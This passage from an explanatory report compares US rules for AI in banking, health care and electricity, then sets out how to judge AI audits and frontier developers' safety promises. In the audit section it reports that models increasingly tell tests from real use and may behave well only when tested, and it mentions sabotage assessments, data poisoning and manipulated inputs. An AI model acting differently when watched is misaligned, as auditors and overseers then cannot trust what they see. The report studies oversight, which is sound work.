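| Banks | Any size | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
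| Models | Quantitative methods in general | Only complex ones; simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules do not count |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes |
| Independence | Validators generally should not build or use the model | Enough independence to stay objective; rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
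| Failure to follow the guidance | No direct penalty, but examiners often used it as a yardstick | The text rules out supervisory criticism on this ground |

FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the OCC had already told small banks they did not need to validate models every year. SR 26-2 also lets a bank use a model before validation if the need is urgent, provided the bank gives closer attention to the model's limits and adds suitable controls. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new approach as more principles-based.

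SR 26-2 covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", and left each bank to choose suitable controls for it. If a bank used a language model to read payslips and passed the figures to its credit model, the guidance would cover only the credit model. A sensible validator would test both, since a misread payslip produces a wrong score however good the credit model is.

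The OCC (2026) addressed part of this gap in a framework for its examiners, published on 4 November. The framework groups 16 components, including testing, cybersecurity and independent challenge, and suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, with less weight on how technically sophisticated the AI is. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, though a bank would be unwise to ignore the questions its examiner may ask.

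In September, the state regulators' umbrella group published a similar document for state examiners, with questions, document lists and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

### How examiners use guidance that does not bind

An examiner can't penalise a bank simply for ignoring SR 26-2. But a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. Federal banking law lets regulators order a bank to stop such practices, and in some cases fine it.

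The examiner therefore has to argue that the problem endangers the bank. Failing to validate a model is not enough by itself, but the examiner might have a case if the bank had lent $4 billion using a model nobody had checked and defaults were twice the forecast. Examiners usually start with a "matter requiring attention", a written demand that the bank fix a problem, and regulators can escalate if it doesn't.

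Regulators have recently set a higher threshold for such criticism. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reproduces an OCC announcement directing examiners towards issues that materially affect a bank's soundness or legal compliance. The OCC may also take action against a large bank for practices it would tolerate in a small one. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to scrap these policies, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled threats.

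Banks have firmer duties on computer security. Federal standards require each bank to run an information security programme and test its main controls, and a separate rule gives it 36 hours to tell its regulator about a serious incident. These rules protect the bank's systems and data in general, but they do not specify a test for whether a fraudster can fool a credit model with a carefully invented application.

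### Fair-lending rules after July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that now include race, sex and age. For almost fifty years its implementing rule, Regulation B, recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test", so a rejected applicant could challenge a credit model without proving that the lender intended to discriminate.

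In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes Regulation B, amended it to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not recognise the effects test (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The change took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

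The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws whose text refers to the effects of an action. The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA has no such language. The agency also fears that lenders worried about these claims will take race and sex into account when they design policies, or avoid cheaper and more innovative methods.

Opponents, who wrote most of the roughly 64,500 comments, read the same history differently. A 1976 Senate report said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices and cited the leading employment case. The CFPB acknowledges the report but gives more weight to the statutory text. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows claims based on effects, and Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading.

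The policy dispute matters more for AI. Supporters of the change point out that a lender who deliberately uses a stand-in for race still breaks the law. That covers a manager who chooses postcodes to exclude Black applicants, but not a model that finds the same pattern without anyone at the bank intending to discriminate. Machine-learning models search for such patterns.

On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule, according to Rouzer's announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this is the second such lawsuit.

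The rule leaves other protections in place. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged that the company had failed to test its AI underwriting for disparate impact. ECOA still requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, even if the lender's model is hard to explain.

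Lenders generally may not ask personal-loan applicants for their race or sex. To produce its table, the bank in the example would therefore have to estimate sex from first names, a method known as proxy analysis. Some commenters asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders may use it to check their own compliance. A bank that stops checking may avoid creating an awkward document, but it also loses its best chance of finding the women it wrongly turned away.

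### The FDA's review of AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, including software that reads scans or detects disease. The usual route is for a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New types of devices with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. FDA staff examine the company's test results in each case, whereas under the EU AI Act's internal control procedure, the provider assesses its own documentation.

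An AI device can also change after its review. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a company to submit a plan that describes future changes and how the company will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

Suppose a company develops software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays. It tests the software on 500 patients with the condition:

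| Age | Patients | Collapsed lungs found |
|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 450 | 432 (96%) |
| 80 and over | 50 | 38 (76%) |
| All | 500 | 470 (94%) |

In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies report how their device software performs for relevant groups, such as those defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Guidance is not binding, so a company can use another approach. But the company needs the FDA's permission to sell, which gives the guidance more force than an ordinary recommendation. If the software misses a quarter of the cases in the oldest patients, for example, reviewers can ask why. If the answer is poor, they can refuse authorisation or restrict the product to younger patients. The FDA has not set a maximum difference between groups, so the result depends partly on the reviewer's judgement and on the benefits of the device.

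### Cybersecurity as a legal condition of sale

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) cites WannaCry, a ransomware attack that affected hospitals and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 attack on a German hospital that forced patients to go elsewhere. In December 2022, Congress added a section on cybersecurity, 524B, to the main law on medical devices. It applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that an attacker could exploit. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, counting even a USB port that technicians use only for servicing.

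A manufacturer that applies to sell such a device must:

- submit a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- release patches on a justified regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks
- supply a software bill of materials, a list of the software components in the device.

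The FDA's advice on how to meet these duties is optional, but the duties are binding. The X-ray company is legally required to submit a plan for patches, however well its software reads X-rays. Reporting results by age is only recommended, so the company may still persuade the reviewers without doing it.

Section 524B applies when a manufacturer submits a device for review, so hospitals can keep using older machines that do not meet it until a modification requires a new submission. A patch may also fail to protect a model from images that an attacker has altered to deceive it. The general duty of reasonable assurance can cover such attacks, but Congress did not prescribe a test for them.

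False claims about security carry a separate risk under the False Claims Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025). In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses.

The FDA has also turned an international standard into law. Since 2 February 2026, its quality system rules for manufacturers have incorporated ISO 13485, the standard for managing the quality of medical devices. A device maker must follow the parts the FDA adopted even if it never seeks an ISO certificate.

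### Clinical decision software and accreditation

In 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not review it. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the doctor independently review the basis for its advice. The X-ray software fails the first condition. A tool that suggests a drug from a patient's records and explains why might qualify.

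A different rule covers some of these tools when they are supplied through electronic health record systems. Certification under a federal programme is voluntary for vendors of these systems, but hospitals without certified software can lose Medicare income, so most large vendors take part. From January 2025 the programme required certified vendors to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including the data behind each tool, its tested performance and how the developer dealt with bias, but it set no minimum performance. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements. Hospitals should check the status of that proposal and can ask for the same information in their purchase contracts.

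Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under it gave hospitals until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule would not necessarily cover a tool that never uses race. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a widely used program measured patients' needs by their past medical costs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

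Voluntary schemes try to cover both security and bias. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance covers data security, bias assessment and monitoring, and the two organisations planned a voluntary certification based on it. URAC, another health care accreditor, launched an AI accreditation for developers and users the same year. ISO would call URAC's scheme certification rather than accreditation, so a buyer still needs to ask who has checked URAC's competence.

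### How reliability standards became mandatory

On 14 August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into trees. A software fault had silenced the alarms in the local utility's control room, so its operators did not realise how serious the problem was. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

The organisation now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) had already written reliability standards for the industry. Investigators found that the utility, FirstEnergy, had violated several of them, but NERC could not fine it because compliance was voluntary. A joint US-Canadian task force's top recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties, and Congress adopted it in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

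The first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. Power companies and other interested parties help draft each standard and vote on it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a subject but cannot write one itself. NERC and six regional bodies audit the companies, which also report many violations themselves. Penalties can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC fined a group of companies $10 million for 127 violations of the security standards.

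The reform mainly added a consequence for breaking the standards and a verifier with legal powers. The industry still contributes its expertise to the drafting, which helps make standards workable but also slow to produce. FERC ordered a standard on monitoring traffic inside utilities' protected networks in January 2023 and approved it in June 2025. Major control centres have until 2028 to comply, and an AI model bought in 2023 will probably be obsolete by then.

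### Security standards for AI in a control room

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards apply to AI software if it runs on equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. They have no separate requirements for AI, but they impose stricter duties on systems that could do more damage. Software that operators use to decide which lines to switch would probably qualify. Software that forecasts the next day's demand might not, although an attacker who corrupted the forecast could leave the operator short of power.

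| Standard | What the company must do | What this leaves open for AI |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-005 | Control connections to the protected network | Whether the model can trust data from an approved source |
| CIP-007 | Manage accounts and check for security patches at least every 35 days | Weaknesses in a model that no patch fixes |
| CIP-010 | Authorise and record changes to important systems | How to test a retrained model |
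| CIP-013 | Assess security risks from suppliers | How to check the training data for poisoning |

These standards protect the computer systems around a model better than they protect its recommendations from manipulation. A utility could pass its audit while an attacker slowly alters sensor readings to make the AI recommend operating the wrong switch. NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure may address such attacks, but it will be voluntary.

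The reliability standards also leave fairness to other laws. If a utility's AI system always chose the same poor district for rolling blackouts, the utility could still keep the grid stable and comply with every CIP standard. Residents would have to rely on state utility regulators or general discrimination law. ECOA covers one narrow part of the business. A utility that bills customers after they use electricity is giving them credit, so it cannot demand a larger deposit from a customer because of her race.

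### Technical rules for security, discrimination law for bias

| | Banks | Health care | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm behind the technical rules | Losses from bad models | Injured patients and disabled hospitals | The 2003 blackout |
| Binding security rules | Information security standards and incident reporting | Section 524B for connected devices | CIP standards |
| Who checks security | Bank examiners | FDA reviewers | NERC and regional auditors |
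| Possible result of a security failure | Enforcement order or fine | Refusal of authorisation or legal action | Fine |
| Main rules on bias | ECOA, the Fair Housing Act and state law | Section 1557 and the FDA's review of safety and effectiveness | General discrimination law |
| Who can act on bias | Regulators, states and rejected applicants | The health department, the FDA and patients | State regulators and customers |

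Regulators in all three sectors tend to enforce security through technical requirements and address bias through discrimination law. Electricity fits this pattern best. An auditor can ask a utility for its patch records before anything goes wrong, but customers who suspect unfair blackouts have to collect the evidence themselves.

Health care is the main exception, because FDA reviewers can treat poor performance in one group as a defect in the product. Patients don't have to prove that anybody intended to discriminate, or even know that the software exists. Lending has an older exception, a technical requirement inside a discrimination rule. Under Regulation B, a lender may use age in a credit-scoring system only if the system is statistically sound and the lender revalidates it periodically, and the system may not count old age against an applicant. The CFPB's 2026 change removed a reference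 to the effects test from the commentary on such systems.

There are exceptions for security too. A bank regulator may have to rely on the broad idea of an unsafe practice, and Illumina faced a fraud claim. More importantly, the technical rules mostly cover passwords, patches, networks and suppliers. None of the three sectors has a general pass mark for a model's resistance to poisoned data or deceptive inputs, so assessing that resistance often depends on judgement, much as assessing fairness does.

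Part of the reason is that engineers have agreed for decades on what a missing security patch is, while there is still no consensus on which differences between groups are unfair. The FDA can still ask why software misses more collapsed lungs in patients over 80 without a universal definition of fairness. A bank examiner could ask a similar question about the 4,000 women in the loan table if the bank had kept the figures.

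## Judging whether an audit is worth relying on

Where no regulator has set a pass mark, an audit's result depends heavily on the auditor's judgement. Most customers see only a short summary of that judgement, often one that the audited company wrote. Seven questions help them decide how much to rely on the audit.

| Question | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the auditor? | The fee, and any other work the auditor does for the company | A fee too low to pay for the tests |
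| What were the criteria? | The pass marks, and the date somebody set them | "Best practice", with no document named |
| What access did the auditor have? | A list of the systems, records and staff the auditor could reach | Policies and a public demonstration only |
| Which version did the auditor examine? | The model, filters, tools and test dates | A product name only |
| What did the auditor leave out? | Exclusions, with reasons | No exclusions at all |
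| What did the company publish? | The report, or the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair | A summary the auditor never approved |
| What happened afterwards? | Failures, repairs and retests | No failures and no changes |

### Who chose and paid the auditor

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 its High Court made the most polluting plants hire a private auditor every year. Auditors had to hold relevant degrees, renew their certification every two years and stop auditing a plant after three years. By 2009 the plants, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

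Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* how they tested a reform with the regulator. They left 240 plants in the old system and moved 233 others, chosen at random, to a new one for two years. It differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $960) per audit.
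- Independent experts measured the pollution again after 20% of the auditors' visits, typically within a week.
- In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that auditors under the old system found 7% of plants exceeding the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% exceeded it.

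| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that auditors placed just below the particulate limit | 73% | 39% |
| Plants that the independent measurements placed there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement came from the system rather than from better auditors. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state.

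The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Money may have been important, since under the old system plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that could cost 40,000 to do properly. Some of the most reputable auditors told Duflo and colleagues that they had cut back or closed their audit business because accurate reporting was not profitable.

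A buyer can do a similar calculation for an AI audit. If ISO/IEC 42006 calls for 11.5 auditor days and the certifier charged $4,000, the fee comes to about $350 a day, which means either the certifier is losing money or someone skipped part of the work.

### How far Gujarat's results apply to AI

AI auditors have the same conflict of interest when the audited company chooses and pays them, as it usually does for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and New York's bias audits. Strict qualification rules did not solve this problem in Gujarat, so training rules for AI auditors are unlikely to solve it on their own.

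The reform should work best for audits that many companies need and that any competent auditor would carry out in much the same way. New York's bias audits nearly fit this description because the city prescribes the calculation. The city could assign auditors at random, pay them from a charge on employers, and have a second auditor recalculate one audit in five from the raw data.

Such a scheme would be harder to apply to frontier AI developers. There are few of them and few specialised auditors, so a random draw might send an expert on biological weapons to test a model for deception. The results would also be harder to check. A second team in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the result with a legal limit, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a model would help a terrorist.

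Repeat checks also deter less when there are few audits. Suppose an auditor falsifies every report and a second team checks each report with a probability of one in five. The chance that the team has checked at least one report is 89% after ten reports but only 36% after two. A regulator that oversees a handful of developers should therefore recheck most or all audits.

Duflo and colleagues expected the reform to matter less for Gujarat's largest plants, because their auditors are large, mostly non-profit institutions with reputations to protect. Several leading AI testing organisations are also non-profits. But a reputation is weak protection if a client is valuable enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before the accounting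 scandal that destroyed both firms.

### Criteria, access and version

Two auditors can examine the same system and give it different grades because they use different criteria. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite a count of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies and argue that this makes it hard for regulators to compare audits. Their own firm, Eticas, gives a model its worst severity rating if it reveals personal data from its training in 30% of trials. For data that a user typed in, the threshold is 60%, because the user at least knows about the exposure. Another auditor could just as reasonably use 10% for both. Eticas published these thresholds as an example and keeps most of the others private, so its clients' customers would have to ask for them.

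Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor sends inputs to the system and reads its outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also sees some of the system's workings, such as the reasoning a model writes before it answers.
- **White-box:** the auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor can study training data, source code, internal documents and logs, or test a version without safeguards.

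Most outside testers of frontier models get only black-box access, often for a few days or weeks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes this limitation more serious. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a black-box audit. An auditor with logs of real use has a better chance of noticing that the model behaves differently outside tests.

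A tester may not have examined the model named in the report. According to Brundage and colleagues, model providers have updated models during an evaluation and switched to weaker or compressed versions without notice when their servers were busy. Changing a filter or adding a tool can also make the result out of date, as with the parcel company's agent.

### Omissions, publication and consequences

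An audit can be accurate about everything it covers and still mislead people about the company. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a chatbot's filters block dangerous requests, while the company stores the model's weights on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including models that only its own staff use.

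Good auditors make their omissions easy to find. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list three ways a model can leak personal data but have tests for only two. They record the third, leaks from one customer's data to another's, as an empty entry. A customer that shares a system with its competitors can then see that the risk it cares about most hasn't been tested.

Developers publish their tests of frontier AI models inconsistently, and sometimes mention outside testers without naming them or explaining their methods. They may have good reasons to withhold details in areas such as biological weapons. An auditor can help by reading the full document and telling the public whether the redactions are justified. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has done this for at least one safety document.

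A second part of the Gujarat experiment helps answer the last question. The regulator more than doubled inspections for a random half of a larger group of plants, from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Inspectors cited those plants for violations more than twice as often, but the regulator did not close significantly more of them or cut off their electricity or water more often. In a preliminary analysis, Duflo and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in pollution. They suggest that the extra visits had little effect because a serious penalty was still several steps away.

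The consequence of an AI audit is often that the developer fixes a problem. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

Suppose the vendor of the parcel company's hiring agent tells the company, "In March 2027 an independent auditor found our agent secure and free of bias." The parcel company asks the seven questions and learns that the vendor chose the auditor and paid $3,000, and that one tester spent a day testing a public demonstration without pass marks. The demonstration used an older model and could not send emails. The tester did not test for data theft, the vendor wrote the summary, and nothing changed afterwards. The tester may have reported the day's work honestly, but the audit provides no evidence on whether an attacker could make the agent email applicants' addresses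 to a stranger.

### How well AI developers have kept their promises

Sixteen companies made voluntary AI commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored them on eight commitments, using their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

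A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also get a zero. Companies have a better reason for secrecy about security than about most of the other commitments.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the promises twelve companies make in documents explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks. They scored each company on 65 criteria, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), and weighted the criteria by importance. The criteria come from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than optional ones ("we may").

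The overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Auditing was a particular weakness. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside testers' findings.

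| Company | Overall | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |

These scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, not what they did. OpenAI could have an internal audit team that its framework does not mention, and a company could raise its score by adding promises it does not act on. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its tests), although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Anthropic scored 75% for outside audits even though its policy limited them to checking whether staff had followed procedures, not whether the safeguards worked.

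The scoring also depends on judgement, such as whether a criterion is "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%) addressed. The researchers published their reasons for every score so that others can check them. They work for SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, the company with the highest score for outside audits. They disclose this connection, but a reader should look for this kind of conflict in any audit.

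Companies can also rewrite their promises. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In February 2026, after the scoring ended, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally, though it published a long explanation. The scores are therefore out of date for at least one company, and anyone who relies on a framework should keep a dated copy.

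Assessments from 2026 do not give comparable scores. Bengio and colleagues found in February that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

### Which frontier developers have had outside checks

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the outside checks that used non-public information or access, as of January 2026.

| Developer | Who carried out the checks | What they examined |
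|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The US and UK government institutes, METR and other reviewers | Models before release; risks from a coding model and its likely successors; plans for managing the risks of a model that anyone can download |
| Anthropic | The US and UK government institutes and METR | Models before release; the method and evidence behind a report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work |
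| Google DeepMind | Outside testers, usually unnamed | Little public detail |
| Meta, Mistral and xAI | Outside testers, less consistently | Varies |
| Chinese developers | No known outside tests before release | – |

OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's models. A competitor has the expertise to do this well, but it has a commercial interest in the result and may want the other company to treat it leniently next time.

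Most of these checks tested a model, and few came close to an audit of the company. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first true audits of a frontier developer, but at the lowest of the levels they propose. They knew of no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 could improve on this record, depending on how much access they allow.

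### Proposals for deeper audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that people can tell a quick check from a thorough one.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor does | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests several versions of a system from outside; reads some internal documents; interviews key staff | Feasible now |
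| 2. Moderate | At least several months | Sees some of the model's workings; repeats a sample of the company's own tests; checks that the audited model is the one in use | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | Has full access to all models; monitors continuously; can investigate any concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Verifies enough to detect deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |

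They recommend Level 1 for every frontier developer and Level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. At Level 1, for example, the auditor has to take the company's word for how it trained the model. A developer could probably hide a dangerous model from its auditor at these levels. Auditors at the higher levels would look for hidden models by accounting for the company's computing power, much as a tax inspector compares declared income with bank records.

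To keep auditors independent, the proposal also recommends that the lead auditor own no shares in the developer, that the fee not depend on the result, and that people who move between developers and auditors wait before taking part in an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or a charge on the whole industry could pay auditors instead of the developer. They don't choose between these options because they found little evidence on which works best. Insurers have a clear reason to want accurate results, since they pay when something goes wrong, but some currently exclude AI risks.

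Brundage and colleagues want to require accreditation for private auditors. A non-profit oversight body, whose standards the government approves, would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model this on the board that Congress created after Enron to oversee the auditors of US public companies. Two of the bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would similarly rely on independent verification organisations.

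Supporters argue that private verifiers can pay higher salaries than a government agency and adapt faster. But if developers can choose among several licensed verifiers, the verifiers have a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's certified auditors had. A licence therefore needs at least some of Gujarat's other safeguards, especially repeat checks by people the developer did not choose. Many of those who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they could gain from a larger market for audits.

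### The case against compulsory audits

Critics argue that the measures are too immature to put into law. Auditors disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability, and models may have seen published test questions during training. If the law prescribed today's tests, developers would learn to pass them, and the tests might be obsolete within a year. Brundage and colleagues reply that the law should set the goals and let an oversight body update the methods. An auditor can also check some claims without any new science, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised before a release. This is a good answer for audits of a company's claims, but a much weaker one for audits meant to certify a model as safe.

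Cost is another objection. In Gujarat, proper audits and repeat checks added about $580 per plant per year. The researchers valued the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per plant, but both figures were rough, and they could not rule out that the reform brought no net benefit. Nobody has comparable figures for frontier AI. A $5 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 1% of that revenue, but it would bankrupt a 40-person vendor. The usual reply is to require deep audits only where a failure could do great harm. Supporters add that when audits are voluntary, only careful developers pay for them.

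There may also be too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR has 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. Small firms may refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. Proposed remedies include training academics, pairing specialists with large accounting firms, and protecting auditors from some lawsuits if they follow good practice. The Pentagon's experience with CMMC is a reason to count the qualified auditors before setting a deadline, and to postpone the deadline if there are too few.

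An audit can reassure people more than it should. Many people believe a financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance, and customers could misread an AI audit in the same way. Clearly stating the assurance level and an expiry date would help those who read them, but many people will learn only that an audit took place.

Self-certification can falsely reassure people too. Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX under powers delegated by the US aviation regulator, and 346 people died in two crashes. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees meant to represent the regulator's interests said they felt undue pressure from management.

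Developers worry most about leaks. An auditor with access to a model's weights is another target for thieves, and an auditor who works for two competitors might carry ideas from one to the other. Financial auditors and security testers already handle similar secrets by working on the client's premises, using monitored computers and dividing sensitive material among the team. Software can also let an auditor run tests without seeing the model itself. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, the deepest audits would therefore require developers to trust outsiders with direct access. Some developers' own security is also imperfect, since thieves have already stolen research from at least two of them.
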